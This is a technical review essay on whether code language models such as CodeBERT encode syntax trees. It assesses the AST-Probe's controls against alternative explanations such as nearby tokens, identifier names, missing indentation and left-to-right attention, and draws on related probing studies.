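| Dependencies, trained ELMo | 94.0 | 74 | 80 |
| Phrases, embeddings | 75.9 | 1,149 | 1,181 |
| Phrases, random ELMo | 77.6 | 1,081 | 877 |
| Phrases, trained ELMo | 86.4 | 570 | 603 |

On dependencies, training ELMo raises the probe's accuracy by only 3.7 points but shortens the online code by 30 per cent. Voita and Titov take such contrasts as evidence that codelength distinguishes trained from random models better than accuracy does. Some of the contrast is due to scale, though, because the same 3.7 points remove 38 per cent of the probe's errors.

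The phrase task is closer to the AST-Probe's, since its labels belong to spans of several tokens. By the online code, random layers need 68 kilobits fewer than the embeddings and trained layers need 579 fewer, so mixing without training provides about 12 per cent of the benefit. By the variational code, the reductions are 304 and 578 kilobits, which makes the share 53 per cent. The two codes put the three representations in the same order but differ greatly on the share of the benefit that comes from the random network, although Voita and Titov stress that the codes agree. One possible reason for the difference is that a probe on random ELMo needs many examples, which the online code penalises heavily, but ends up with fairly simple weights.

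Codelength also distinguishes two reasons a control can do badly. No code can save more bits than the mutual information between vectors and labels, so the embeddings do badly partly because a context-free vector lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. The random layers have mixed in more context, but it is harder for the probe to extract. Zhang and Bowman had earlier found a sign of this difficulty, as their untrained LSTMs fell far behind when the probe had little training data.

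Pimentel and Cotterell define a similar measure, Bayesian mutual information, as the information a learner with given prior beliefs can extract after $N$ examples. In their set-up it starts at zero. As $N$ grows, it approaches the usable information of the learner's family, or the full mutual information if the family includes the true distribution. In between it can be negative, because with very few examples a learner overfits BERT's long vectors and predicts worse than it would without them.

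Computing the length of an online code for the AST-Probe's labels would take about ten training runs per layer, starting with 20 of the 20,000 programs. CodeBERT-0 and CodeBERTrand have almost the same F1 after full training, and comparing their code lengths would show whether the probe also learns equally fast from both. The probe would first need a loss that assigns probabilities to the distances.

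### Python without its indentation

The puzzle began from the premise that the text fixes the tree. For Python this holds only if the text includes its layout. Compare

```python
if ready:
    load()
run()
```

with

```python
if ready:
    load()
    run()
```

Both programs have the same nine tokens in the same order and differ only in line breaks and indentation, which put `run()` outside the `if` statement in the first and inside it in the second. If the two versions were equally common, the tokens without that whitespace would be missing 1 bit about the tree, and neither a parser nor a language model could recover it. A wrong guess would end both `if_statement` and `block` at the wrong token, so the probe would miss two constituents.

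A probing experiment can easily drop the code's layout by accident. Spaces and newlines are not part of the AST, according to the documentation of *Aligning BPE and AST*, a library that matches a model's tokens to Python syntax trees. The library marks them as belonging to no node. A structural probe needs one vector per leaf of the tree. If an experimenter gets these vectors by passing the model a list of the leaves, the input won't include the indentation.

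Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado don't mention in the instructions for their replication package whether indentation and line breaks reach CodeBERT. Their filter for syntax errors doesn't show that they do, because it checks the program given to the parser, which could differ from the model's input.

If the layout is missing, the probe can't reach an F1 of 1 on Python, and part of CodeBERT's apparent failure to represent the tree comes from the input. The missing layout would affect the gap less directly, since the controls receive the same tokens. But a trained model could better predict where a block ends, for instance from which function calls usually go together, and the probe would then get credit for a tree that can't be parsed from the tokens. JavaScript and Go mark most blocks with braces, which remain as tokens, and their gaps over CodeBERTrand are nearly as large as Python's,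 so missing indentation can't account for most of the result. Running the Python experiment with and without the layout would show how much it matters.

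## Could cues simpler than syntax produce the gap?

CodeBERT's training doubled the AST-Probe's F1 on Python. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado conclude that this training added the syntax tree to the model's hidden states. But the probe is trained to rank distances and guess labels, and several cues simpler than a tree could help it do that. The two controls rule out token identities and positions on their own, but not a cue that becomes easy for the probe to read only after the network is trained, such as which tokens are nearby.

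### Positions and keywords

Much of a program's structure appears in predictable places. For example, the first argument of a call usually comes two tokens after the function's name. In *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how much of this structure such regularities capture. (This is a different Shen from the one whose binary trees the AST-Probe uses.) Their dataset, CodeSyntax, marks 1.3 million pairs of related tokens, such as an `if` and its `else`, in 18,701 Python functions.

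For each of 43 kinds of relation, they found the attention head that most often gave its highest weight to the right token. They compared that head with two rules that use no model. One picks the token a fixed number of places later, and the other picks the next occurrence of a particular keyword. When the right answer is a block of code, the strict score accepts only its first token and the loose score accepts any token in it.

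| Python, per cent correct | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Better of offset and keyword | 49.4 | 66.8 |
| CuBERT | 39.2 | 64.3 |
| CodeBERT | 33.1 | 56.0 |
| RoBERTa | 34.5 | 49.4 |

The combined rule beats every model on both scores, although CuBERT, another early code model, comes within 2.5 points on the loose score. The result is reversed in English, where RoBERTa's heads score 62.7 and the best offsets score 47.1.

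These results don't contradict the AST-Probe's, because they measure something else. An attention head is one small part of one layer, and Shen, Chen and colleagues didn't train anything on the relations. A hidden state at CodeBERT's fifth layer draws on the output of sixty heads, and the AST-Probe fits about 100,000 weights to such states using 20,000 correct trees. Shen, Chen and colleagues also counted some answers as errors that aren't obviously bad. In 45 of the 50 CuBERT mistakes they checked for Python calls, the head's answer was a parenthesis, and a head that links a function's name to its opening parenthesis has arguably identified the call.

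Attention weights are also an incomplete record of what moves between tokens. Each token contributes its attention weight $\alpha$ times a transformed vector $v$, so a large weight on a very short vector transfers almost nothing. In *Naturalness of Attention*, Saad and Sharma (2023) replaced $\alpha$ with the length of $\alpha v$ in Wan and colleagues' measure, the share of strongly connected token pairs that have the same parent in the AST. For Python, the best head's score rose from 54.8 to 83.4 per cent in CodeBERT's second layer and from 38.8 to 76.7 per cent in its fourth. Some of this rise may be an artefact, because they rescaled the lengths to lie between 0 and 1, so a fixed cut-off for "strongly connected" selects different pairs. Still, weights alone probably understate what CodeBERT's attention does with syntax.

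CodeSyntax is still a good reason to test the AST-Probe against a tougher baseline, such as a tree of fixed shape, which its published results don't include. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) built a baseline of this kind for English in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* For each sentence length, they made a "majority tree" from the most common links in training sentences of that length. The majority tree ignores the words, yet the structural probe on BERT beat its distance correlation by only 0.078.

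For code, a baseline that uses no hidden states could split every program from left to right and give each gap between neighbouring tokens the label that the same two tokens most often had in the training programs. Right-branching trees beat CodeBERT's layer 0 in Wan and colleagues' experiment, so this baseline might well beat both of the AST-Probe's controls. If it scored 0.50 on Python, the unexplained part of CodeBERT's score would shrink from 0.38 to 0.25.

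### Nearby tokens

A more serious possibility is that the trained hidden states contain imperfect information about the surrounding tokens, and the probe infers the tree from that. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis. To measure how much of this information BERT's hidden states contain, they trained small classifiers to predict a nearby word from a single hidden state, choosing among 8,282 words. At layer 0, the classifiers were right 6 to 12 per cent of the time. At the best layers, they predicted the next word correctly in 62.3 per cent of cases and the previous word in 51.2 per cent. Accuracy fell to 24.2 per cent for words two places away and 14.7 per cent for words three away.

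The immediate neighbours were clearest in layers 2 and 3, and more distant words in layers 5 and 6. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that this could explain why probes for parts of speech do best on low layers and probes for syntax on middle ones. The AST-Probe's peak at CodeBERT's fifth layer would fit this explanation about as well as it fits a stored tree.

Neither of the AST-Probe's controls can rule out the hypothesis, because neither is likely to preserve much information about a token's neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that even a random network that preserved this information well couldn't rule out the hypothesis, because the trained network might compress it in a more useful way.

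Kunz and Kuhlmann also tried very small training sets. With up to 512 examples for detecting a dependency link, or 1,024 for naming its type, the probe did better on layer 0 of BERT than on layer 6. If layer 6 held the links in ready-made form, the probe should have needed few examples to find them there. Kunz and Kuhlmann think that the probe starts with easy cases, such as "the" before a noun, and that the plain embeddings in layer 0 make those words easier to memorise.

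Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, had already built the control needed to test the context-only hypothesis. They added a small convolutional layer to ELMo's context-free word vectors, which combined each word with one or two words on either side, and trained this layer together with their probe. On average across their tasks, including one word on each side closed 72 per cent of the gap between the context-free vectors and full ELMo, and including two closed 79 per cent.

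One of the tasks was to name the type of a phrase, which resembles the AST-Probe's labelling of constructs. ELMo beat its own embeddings by 15.4 points on this task, but the two-word window matched ELMo. Anyone who had compared ELMo only with its embeddings might have concluded that it encoded phrase structure, when the neighbouring words were enough to produce the gain.

One reply is that the probe received the start and end of each phrase, and finding these is a large part of rebuilding a tree. Another is that the windowed versions did much worse on words that were far apart. ELMo's F1 for naming a dependency was only 7 points lower for words with eight others between them than for adjacent words, while the windowed versions' F1 fell quickly with distance. Tenney and colleagues conclude that local context can't fully explain ELMo's performance.

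In code, a probe should be able to predict much of the labels from nearby tokens. The conversion to a binary tree leaves a construct's first child in place, so the construct's label belongs to the gap right after that child. In the three-line `for` loop, all seven construct names belong to four gaps: `for` – `x`, `if` – `x`, `x` – `>` and `total` – `+=`. Each of these pairs includes a keyword or operator that reveals most of the label.

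A small window helps less in finding where constructs end. If `total += x` is the only statement under the `if`, the label at `total` – `+=` includes `block`, because a block with a single child merges with that child. If a second statement follows, the label no longer includes `block`. When `x` is replaced with a long sum, any second statement is many tokens away, so a two-token window is too small to determine which label is right.

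The equivalent control for the AST-Probe would be a convolution with a two-token window on top of CodeBERT-0, trained together with the probe. If its F1 came close to 0.75 on Python, nearby tokens would be enough to explain the gap, although CodeBERT might still represent more. If its F1 stayed around 0.5, the context-only hypothesis would have to rely on much more distant tokens, which Kunz and Kuhlmann found that BERT preserves poorly.

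### Meaningful names

A probe for English can also predict links between words from their meanings. In a sentence with "dog", "bone" and "chewed", a reader hardly needs grammar to see which words go together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this by training probes on ordinary sentences, then replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with invented words of the same grammatical form. The correct trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done just as well on the altered sentences.

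All the probes did worse. With the perceptron version, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still led a baseline of context-free word vectors and positions by 20.4 points. The 2019 probe came out of the test looking weaker:

| Lead over the majority tree (distance correlation) | Ordinary words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

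GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the nonsense sentences, below the majority tree and just below a chain that links each word to the next (0.584).

Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar input, since neither the language models nor the probes had been trained on these words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore draw no conclusion about how much syntax BERT has learned. They say that the probes should also be trained on nonsense to determine this, but they had too few invented words to do so. Diego-Simón and colleagues later found that the predictability of individual words made little difference to a structural probe's accuracy, which suggests that odd word choices alone don't cause much of a drop. But unlikely real words still have meanings, so this result doesn't rule out the possibility that semantics helps the probe.

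Variable and function names can help a probe predict the tree, since `append` is usually part of a call and `items` often follows `in`. Renaming variables and functions consistently would test how much the probe relies on these cues. A parser treats `total` and `v7` as the same kind of token, so renaming changes only the words at the tree's leaves. No one appears to have published this test for a probe that rebuilds ASTs.

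In the closest study, *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on five current language models to recognise eleven variable roles, such as accumulating values, as `total` does in the loop. A probe's score was how often it ranked a variable with the role above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. When they gave the target variable a neutral name, the probes lost at most 1.7 percentage points and still scored about 0.88. A classifier that used only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492.

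So the probes hardly depended on the variable's own name. But Vasson and colleagues left all the other names and the comments in place, and the probes could still have used those. In another test, the researchers edited programs so that a variable no longer had its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for a classifier that used only the text of the code. Yet the probes still classified 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables as having the role. They seem to respond partly to how the variable behaves and partly to familiar-looking code around it.

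A test for the AST-Probe would be to rename every identifier in both the training and test programs, then measure the gap again. Nobody has run it, but the gap would probably shrink less than BERT's lead did in English, because keywords and punctuation determine most of a program's tree.

### Distance and depth

Diego-Simón and colleagues suspect that the 2019 probe's weakness on distant and deeply nested words comes partly from its training data, in which links between adjacent words dominate.

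Their controlled sentences show how easily distance and depth get mixed up. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest of the three subject–verb links joins the adjacent words "fox" and "protects", while the shallowest joins "mouse" and "moves", which are farthest apart. Accuracy rose towards the inner pairs, so distance mattered more than depth. For the innermost pair, the raw hidden states did as well as the trained probe.

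The probe was also more easily misled when a noun beside the verb agreed with it in number. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it linked "moves" to "mouse" less reliably than when the second noun was plural. It may be relying partly on whether two words look compatible, a simpler cue than whether they belong together in the sentence. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that some errors may come from the language models, or from using a linear probe on a non-linear encoding.

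The AST-Probe can't favour nearby pairs in this way, because it compares only adjacent tokens. Its score could have a related weakness, though, because F1 gives a small construct like `x > 0` the same weight as a loop that covers forty tokens, and small constructs are usually more common. The probe could therefore get much of its F1 from constructs that fit inside a small window.

One could test whether this happens by computing F1 separately for constructs of 2 to 5 tokens, 6 to 20 tokens and so on, for the controls as well. If the gap vanished for long constructs, that would suggest local cues produce it. A gap that was still large for constructs of forty tokens, after subtracting a right-branching baseline, would be hard to explain without something like a tree. The baseline is needed because many long constructs run to the end of the program.

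### Familiar files and RoBERTa's score

RoBERTa has a large gap even though, unlike the other four models, it didn't train on CodeSearchNet, so familiarity with that collection can't be the main explanation. For CodeBERT, the overlap between its training data and the probe's test programs may also be smaller than the shared source suggests. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, trained the model only on the collection's training part and kept the development and test parts for evaluation. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado describe their programs only as a subset of CodeSearchNet, so the probe's test programs could come from any of the three parts.

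CodeBERT's training data also contained the programs without their trees. A comparison with RoBERTa puts a rough limit on how much familiarity could have helped:

| | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTrand, F1 | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| RoBERTa, F1 | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeBERT, F1 | 0.751 | 0.719 | 0.813 |
| Share of CodeBERT's gap that RoBERTa reaches | 82% | 83% | 86% |

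CodeBERT leads RoBERTa by 0.05 to 0.07. If familiar files helped CodeBERT, they probably added no more than that, and some of the lead presumably comes from learning about code in general.

CodeBERT's training began from RoBERTa's weights, according to the model page for Microsoft's *CodeBERT*, so the comparison is closer than it would be for two unrelated models. Over four fifths of CodeBERT's gap therefore seems to have existed before it trained on any CodeSearchNet functions. The attention results also suggest this, since the two models' heads got almost the same strict score on CodeSyntax.

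This leaves the question of where RoBERTa learned something so useful for parsing Python. It has probably seen some code, though it is unclear how much. Feng and colleagues call it a purely natural-language model, and Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado list only books and Wikipedia as its training data. *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, describes five English collections totaling more than 160 gigabytes, of which books and Wikipedia make up only 16. Most of the rest is news and stories, but 38 gigabytes come from OpenWebText, which *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020) describes as web content from links shared on Reddit. People also share programming tutorials there.

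If the model saw very little code, most of the gap must come from things it can learn from English. Written English has paired brackets and quotation marks, lists with commas, and phrases inside phrases. A model that tracks these will have hidden states that help a probe with Python, even if it has never learned what a `for` statement is. The gap would then be poor evidence that the model had learned Python's grammar. It could still be evidence that the model tracks some structure, since which brackets are open is part of the tree's structure.

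If RoBERTa's training data included a fair amount of code, the model may have learned some real Python grammar, and its high score would be less surprising. To test this, one could train the same architecture on text with all code carefully removed, then run the AST-Probe on it. Feng and colleagues also trained a version of CodeBERT from scratch on only code, and probing it would show how much of CodeBERT's score a model can reach without training on English.

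## Do other tests of code models support the same reading?

Researchers have also compared code models with English models other than RoBERTa, mostly using linear probes that predict one property at a time instead of a whole tree. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, tested four properties, including the type of a token's AST node, and found that the English model BERT came close to the code models. Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, tested eight properties, two of them about the AST. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, repeated their 2021 comparison with fifteen tasks and eight code models.

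*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) adapts the AST-Probe to small models that take syntax trees as input. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) argues that simple probes aren't sufficient for code models. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (December 2025) probes newer models layer by layer, and *CoHalLo* (December 2025) uses the AST-Probe to find errors in generated code.

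| Study | What the probe predicts | Compared with | Embedding control | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmakar and Robbes, 2021 | node type of a token, and three others | chance, BERT | shown at chance | no |
| Karmakar and Robbes, 2023 | 15 properties of tokens and methods | chance, BERT | no | no |
| Troshin and Chirkova | a token's path from the root, tree depth, and six others | simple rules, BERT | no | no |
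| Majdinasab and colleagues | positions, children and labels of nodes | a simpler target | no | similarity of vectors only |
| Anand and colleagues | siblings, tree distance, data flow | other models | no | no |
| *Neuron-Guided Interpretation* | node type of a token | other layers | no | no |
| *CoHalLo* | whole tree, to rank suspect lines | other models | no | no |

The main results of these seven studies don't include a probe's score on an untrained copy of the model, so they can't directly confirm the AST-Probe's gap. They do help show what the gap might consist of.

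### How close BERT comes

The table below gives accuracies from the two studies by Karmakar and Robbes. The last column divides BERT's lead over chance by that of the best code model.

| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model | BERT's share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node type of a token (2021) | 5 | 89.9 | 92.6 | 97% |
| Deepest indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 88% |
| Number of independent paths through a method | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 83% |
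| Category of a keyword or operator | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 64% |
| Whether two adjacent tokens have swapped places | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 7% |

In the 2021 task on node types, BERT even beat CodeBERT (89.5) and GraphCodeBERT (85.5). But the probe classified single tokens, and the type of a token such as `for` or `+` can be identified from the token itself. The task therefore measures vocabulary more than tree structure, and trained embeddings alone might have done well on it.

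The chart of results by layer nevertheless shows layer 0 at chance, possibly because of which token the probes read. Most probes in the 2023 study read a summary token, which the model adds at the start of the input. At layer 0, this token has the same vector whatever program follows it. If the 2021 probes also read the summary token, their layer-0 score had to be at chance, and subtracting it would not show what the probe can do with a token's identity. A random network would be a better control, because it mixes at least some of the program into the summary token.

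The indentation task is closer to syntax. Karmakar and Robbes removed tabs and line breaks from their Java programs, so the probe had to recover the deepest level of nesting from braces and other tokens. BERT came third, ahead of six of the eight code models. Karmakar and Robbes conclude that code models struggle with structure. However, a model could track which block each token belongs to without recording the maximum depth in its summary token. BERT may also have had an advantage because its training included judging whether two sentences belong together, which uses the summary token. The AST-Probe reads every token's own vector, so its high scores are compatible with these low ones.

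Two of the fifteen tasks show a clearer benefit from training on code. When the probe classifies keywords, it might be trained on `int` and `double` and then tested on `float`, so it can't succeed by memorising tokens. All eight code models beat BERT, by 7 to 25 points. Their accuracy peaked in the first layer, which suggests that much of this information was already in the embeddings. The AST-Probe's controls keep CodeBERT's trained embeddings, so the gap between CodeBERT and those controls should mostly exclude this kind of knowledge.

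On the task with swapped tokens, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scored about 70 per cent, while BERT and the other six code models scored below 55 per cent. CodeBERT's training included spotting replaced tokens, a similar task, so its success doesn't necessarily come from a syntax tree.

### Paths, punctuation and training from scratch

Troshin and Chirkova's first syntax task was to predict a token's path from the root of the AST. For example, the path [1, 2, 1] leads to the root's first child, then that node's second child, then that node's first child. They kept the 15 most common paths, and the best encoders they tested got about 99 per cent of tokens right. The second task was to predict the depth of the whole tree, and the typical error was a little under one level. Code models beat BERT on both tasks, and middle layers usually did best, as with the AST-Probe.

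The baseline for paths looked up the most common path for each vocabulary item, which resembles a control that uses embeddings without positions. Adding positions would probably make this baseline much stronger, since the first few tokens of a Java method tend to have the same paths in every program. The baseline for depth used only the number of tokens.

Troshin and Chirkova also trained the architecture of PLBART, a code model with an encoder and a decoder, from scratch on single tasks such as translating Python into Java. Probes usually did much worse on these networks than on the pretrained versions, and sometimes little better than the simple baselines. In one respect this is a tougher comparison than a random network, because these networks had learned something about code. The results suggest that neither the architecture nor just any training on code is enough for high probe scores.

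Another of their experiments bears on the worry about meaningful names. They replaced identifiers with placeholders such as `var1`, and the probes' scores barely changed except when the task was to guess a name. Masking keywords also made little difference. Masking punctuation lowered the scores most, with PLBART's falling close to BERT's or below them. Its hidden states seem to depend more on brackets, commas and similar marks than on names. This fits the suggestion that tracking paired brackets and lists is enough to help a syntax probe. But a program with its punctuation masked is unlike anything in PLBART's training data, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input.

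### High scores in early layers

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* reports that accuracy on AST node types follows a U-shaped curve across layers, with its lowest point at about the ninth layer in Llama-3.1-8B and about the thirty-sixth in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The paper infers that early layers parse the surface of the code, middle layers represent what the program does, and later layers reconstruct syntax for the output.

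The first half of the U, which seems to contradict the AST-Probe's best results in the middle layers, could reflect how well the classifier recognises each token. A classifier can predict many node types from the token alone, and tokens are easiest to recognise near the input. Random labels, which had nothing to do with syntax, also became harder to predict towards the middle of ELMo and RoBERTa. A probe on layer 0 would help to settle this. If it already scored as high as the first layers, the early peak would be no evidence of parsing.

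DeepCodeProbe shows how much a probe's result can depend on the input and the target. It tests four models that compare or summarise programs and take syntax trees, or graphs of the program's control flow, as input. A high probe score may therefore only mean that a model has preserved its input. One model receives the connections of a control-flow graph, and the probe recovered those connections with 98.5 per cent accuracy. For two of the other models, accuracy on the position, children and label of each node was below 15 per cent. When the probe only had to predict whether a node has children, its accuracy for one of these two models was 99 per cent on C programs. But Majdinasab and colleagues don't report the score for always choosing the more common answer, so it's hard to tell how much the 99 per cent means.

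The paper describes the logic of a random-network control and compares trained and untrained models by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Training should make vectors for near-identical programs more alike than vectors for different programs. For one summarisation model, training raised similarity by 6.4 points for near-identical programs but by 9.5 points for different ones. This made the two groups slightly harder to tell apart, although the paper treats the result as a successful validation.

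### Are simple probes too weak?

Anand and colleagues disagree with much of the earlier work. They argue that researchers relied on untested assumptions and that code models encode less syntax than people think.

Anand and colleagues first examine attention. They found that Wan and colleagues, by counting only attention weights above 0.3, had excluded more than 99.5 per cent of the weights. The remaining weights mostly match syntactic relations, but they cover only a small proportion of those relations. With a threshold of 0.05, which gave the best balance between precision and coverage, the best heads covered 30 to 40 per cent. Links between keywords or punctuation and related identifiers were especially rare. In one example, `if` attended to `is` but not to the variable in the condition. These findings are good reasons to distrust the attention results, but they don't directly affect the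 AST-Probe, which reads hidden states instead of attention weights.

The second target is the linear probe. Anand and colleagues used DirectProbe, a method that trains no classifier. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, developed it for English. At the start, every labelled vector is a cluster by itself. The algorithm repeatedly takes the two closest clusters with the same label and merges them, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label. Two clusters $C$ and $C'$ don't overlap if a flat boundary can separate them, which means that some vector $w$ and number $b$ satisfy

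$$w \cdot x + b \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } x \in C, \qquad w \cdot x + b \le -1 \ \text{ for all } x \in C'.$$

If one cluster per label remains when no more merges are possible, a linear classifier can separate the labels perfectly, while more clusters suggest that it can't. A new vector takes the label of the closest cluster, so the method also gives an accuracy.

Anand and colleagues applied this method to pairs of Python tokens, each a keyword and another token, and reported results for the last layer of eight models. To test whether the two tokens belong to the same construct, they concatenated the tokens' hidden states. To test tree distance, which ranged from 2 to 6, they subtracted one state from the other. GraphCodeBERT needed nine clusters for the five distances, and CodeT5 needed seven for the two labels, same construct or not. They conclude that code models encode syntax non-linearly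 and that a simple probe is not sufficient.

Accuracy also fell with distance. For keyword-identifier pairs, GraphCodeBERT's accuracy dropped from 0.79 at distance 2 to 0.49 at distance 6. Anand and colleagues therefore infer that the models don't adequately distinguish structures such as `if var1:`, where the variable is two links from `if`, and `if var1 == var2:`, where each variable is three links away.

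The evidence for non-linearity is weaker than it looks. For the distance between a keyword and an identifier, four of the eight models had exactly five clusters, which means a linear encoding by the method's own criterion. The number of clusters can also exaggerate small departures from linearity. For example, if three points with label A lie at 1, 2 and 3 on a line, three with label B at 5, 6 and 7, and one more A at 8, the last A can't join the other As without enclosing the Bs. That makes three clusters for two labels, yet a single cut at 4 classifies six of the seven points correctly. In an extreme case, Zhou and Srikumar found 1,487 clusters for 17 parts of speech in RoBERTa-large, but a linear classifier still got 99.97 per cent of the same examples right.

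A more basic problem with the distances is that we might expect extra clusters if Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis were true. Anand and colleagues subtracted the hidden states because earlier work had linked the squared length of the difference to the distance in the tree. If this link were exact, pairs at distance 2 would have differences of length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and pairs at distance 3 would have differences of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. In one dimension, these could lie at −1.73, −1.41, 1.41 and 1.73. DirectProbe couldn't merge the two outer points without enclosing the inner ones, so it would find three clusters for two labels. In higher dimensions, differences that point in all directions would form shells around the origin, one inside the other, and no flat boundary could separate them. A structural probe would still read every distance perfectly by measuring the length.

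A similar problem affects the question of whether two tokens belong to the same construct. Say a program has two `if` statements, and each hidden state encodes which of them its token belongs to. The first `if` belongs with the first colon and the second `if` with the second colon. A linear classifier on the joined vectors adds up one score for each token, so it can't check whether the two tokens match. The 2019 probe can easily check this, because matching vectors are close together.

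Troshin and Chirkova's results support this explanation. They repeated all their tests with a three-layer neural network instead of a linear probe, and it did much better on only one task, predicting data flow between two variables. That was also their only task in which the probe received the joined vectors of two tokens. On the two AST tasks, the two probes performed about equally well.

The dissenting result doesn't contradict the AST-Probe's gap, because the two studies measured different properties at different layers. Anand and colleagues classified exact distances between keywords and other tokens in the last layer, where the AST-Probe's scores had already fallen. The AST-Probe ranks the gaps between neighbouring tokens by a squared distance, which isn't a linear function of the hidden states. A probe that was too weak would also tend to miss structure in the trained model, so weakness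 alone couldn't explain a high score there.

Part of their criticism still holds. The AST-Probe's linear label classifier could miss labels that CodeBERT encodes in the combination of two tokens. The low accuracies at larger distances are also a reason not to describe the models as representing complete trees. But DirectProbe needs the same controls as other probes. Although it has no trained weights, it builds its clusters from the correct labels, so it could also learn from token identities. Running it on layer 0 and on a random network would show how much of its accuracy comes from syntax that the model learned.

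### Models that read from left to right

Anand and colleagues also report that larger models encode less about code than smaller ones, but their results are mixed. Averaged over the five distances for keywords and identifiers, CodeGen, with 3.7 billion parameters, and the much smaller GraphCodeBERT both score 0.61. When the second token can be of any kind, CodeGen scores 0.57 and GraphCodeBERT 0.71. But CodeGen, unlike GraphCodeBERT, reads from left to right, so size may not explain the difference.

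In such a model, a causal mask sets the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero whenever token $j$ comes after token $i$, so a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. (Some code models are trained on text with a middle section moved to the end, which lets them use code from both sides of a gap, but the mask stays in place.) Labels in the syntax tree, however, can depend on later tokens. In Python, `(x)` is an expression in parentheses and `(x, y)` is a tuple. The AST-Probe has to predict which label applies at the gap between `(` and `x`, before the model has processed the comma. Similarly, the correct label for `return` depends on whether a value follows it. The model can predict what comes next, as it was trained to do, but its state at `return` cannot depend on what actually follows.

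The true heights can depend on later code too. The gap between `f` and `(` has height 3 in `f(x)` and height 9 in `f(g(h(x)))`, but a left-to-right model has the same hidden states for those two tokens in both programs. This matters less for the tree's shape, because only the order of the heights counts and the distances at later gaps can adjust. But the probe's loss compares gaps across the whole program, so it would penalise the model for lacking information about later code.

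This may help explain why Karmakar and Robbes found two left-to-right models, CodeGPT and CodeGen, to be "severely under-performing" and dropped them. A summary token at the start of the input would be useless in such a model, because the token can't attend to anything after it. A fair test would either give the probe the state at the end of a construct or score only the parts of the tree that the preceding code determines. This is less of a problem for the 2019 probe, because the state at the later of two words can contain information about both.

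The controls also need to change. Llama and Qwen handle positions inside attention, so their layer 0 would be a weaker baseline than CodeBERT-0. A random left-to-right network, on the other hand, could be a stronger baseline than CodeBERTrand. If its attention is nearly uniform, token $i$ receives the average of the tokens up to that point,

$$a_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} v_j, \qquad a_i - a_{i-1} = \frac{v_i - a_{i-1}}{i}.$$

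In CodeBERTrand, every token would receive nearly the same average, which cancels when the probe subtracts neighbouring states. In Llama and Qwen, the causal mask limits each token's average to the tokens so far, so it doesn't cancel completely. This average also carries information about how many brackets are open. At the three closing brackets of `f(g(h(x)))`, the number of open brackets divided by the number of tokens so far is 2/8, 1/9 and 0. An untrained network could therefore give the probe some information about nesting, though the difference between neighbours shrinks as the program gets longer. A matched control for Llama or Qwen should keep the model's own embeddings and causal mask and randomise only the layers above.

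### Does the model use the tree?

Even a perfect readout wouldn't show that the model uses the tree. Agarwal and colleagues found that structural-probe scores did not predict performance on an English grammar test. Code models may show a similar mismatch. Anand and colleagues found that CodeRL, a version of CodeT5 with further training, writes better programs than CodeT5 but encodes no more code relations in its attention. They suspect that fine-tuned and larger models rely on shortcuts and memorised code.

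To find out whether a model uses something, researchers can remove it and see what happens. In amnesic probing, they find the directions from which a probe reads a property, delete them from the hidden states, and let the rest of the model run. The AST-Probe is well suited to this because the rows of its matrix $B$ are orthonormal. The edited state is

$$h' = h - B^{T}Bh, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Bh' = Bh - BB^{T}Bh = 0.$$

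The probe would then get a distance of zero for every gap. If CodeBERT became much worse at filling in masked tokens, it must have been using something in those directions.

This test needs controls. Deleting 128 of 768 dimensions would probably do some damage whatever they contained, so the experimenter should also delete random subspaces of the same size. A new probe might still find the tree in the remaining dimensions, so the removal should be repeated until no new probe can. The deleted directions may also help to identify keywords, so a general loss of accuracy wouldn't show that CodeBERT had used the tree. Stronger evidence would be errors concentrated where the right token depends on distant structure, such as the choice between a comma and a closing bracket in a nested call.

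Among the studies here, *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* comes closest to such an intervention. It identifies neurons that matter much more for one programming language than for the others. Setting 4,656 Python neurons in Llama to zero cut the share of Python problems it solved within three attempts from 46.3 to 7.9 per cent, while zeroing the same number of random neurons only reduced it to 37.8. The model clearly depends on the selected neurons, but the experiment doesn't show that it depends on a syntax tree. The neurons were chosen for their effect on predicting Python, which also requires knowledge of keywords, libraries and common idioms, and removing them also cut Llama's JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 per cent.

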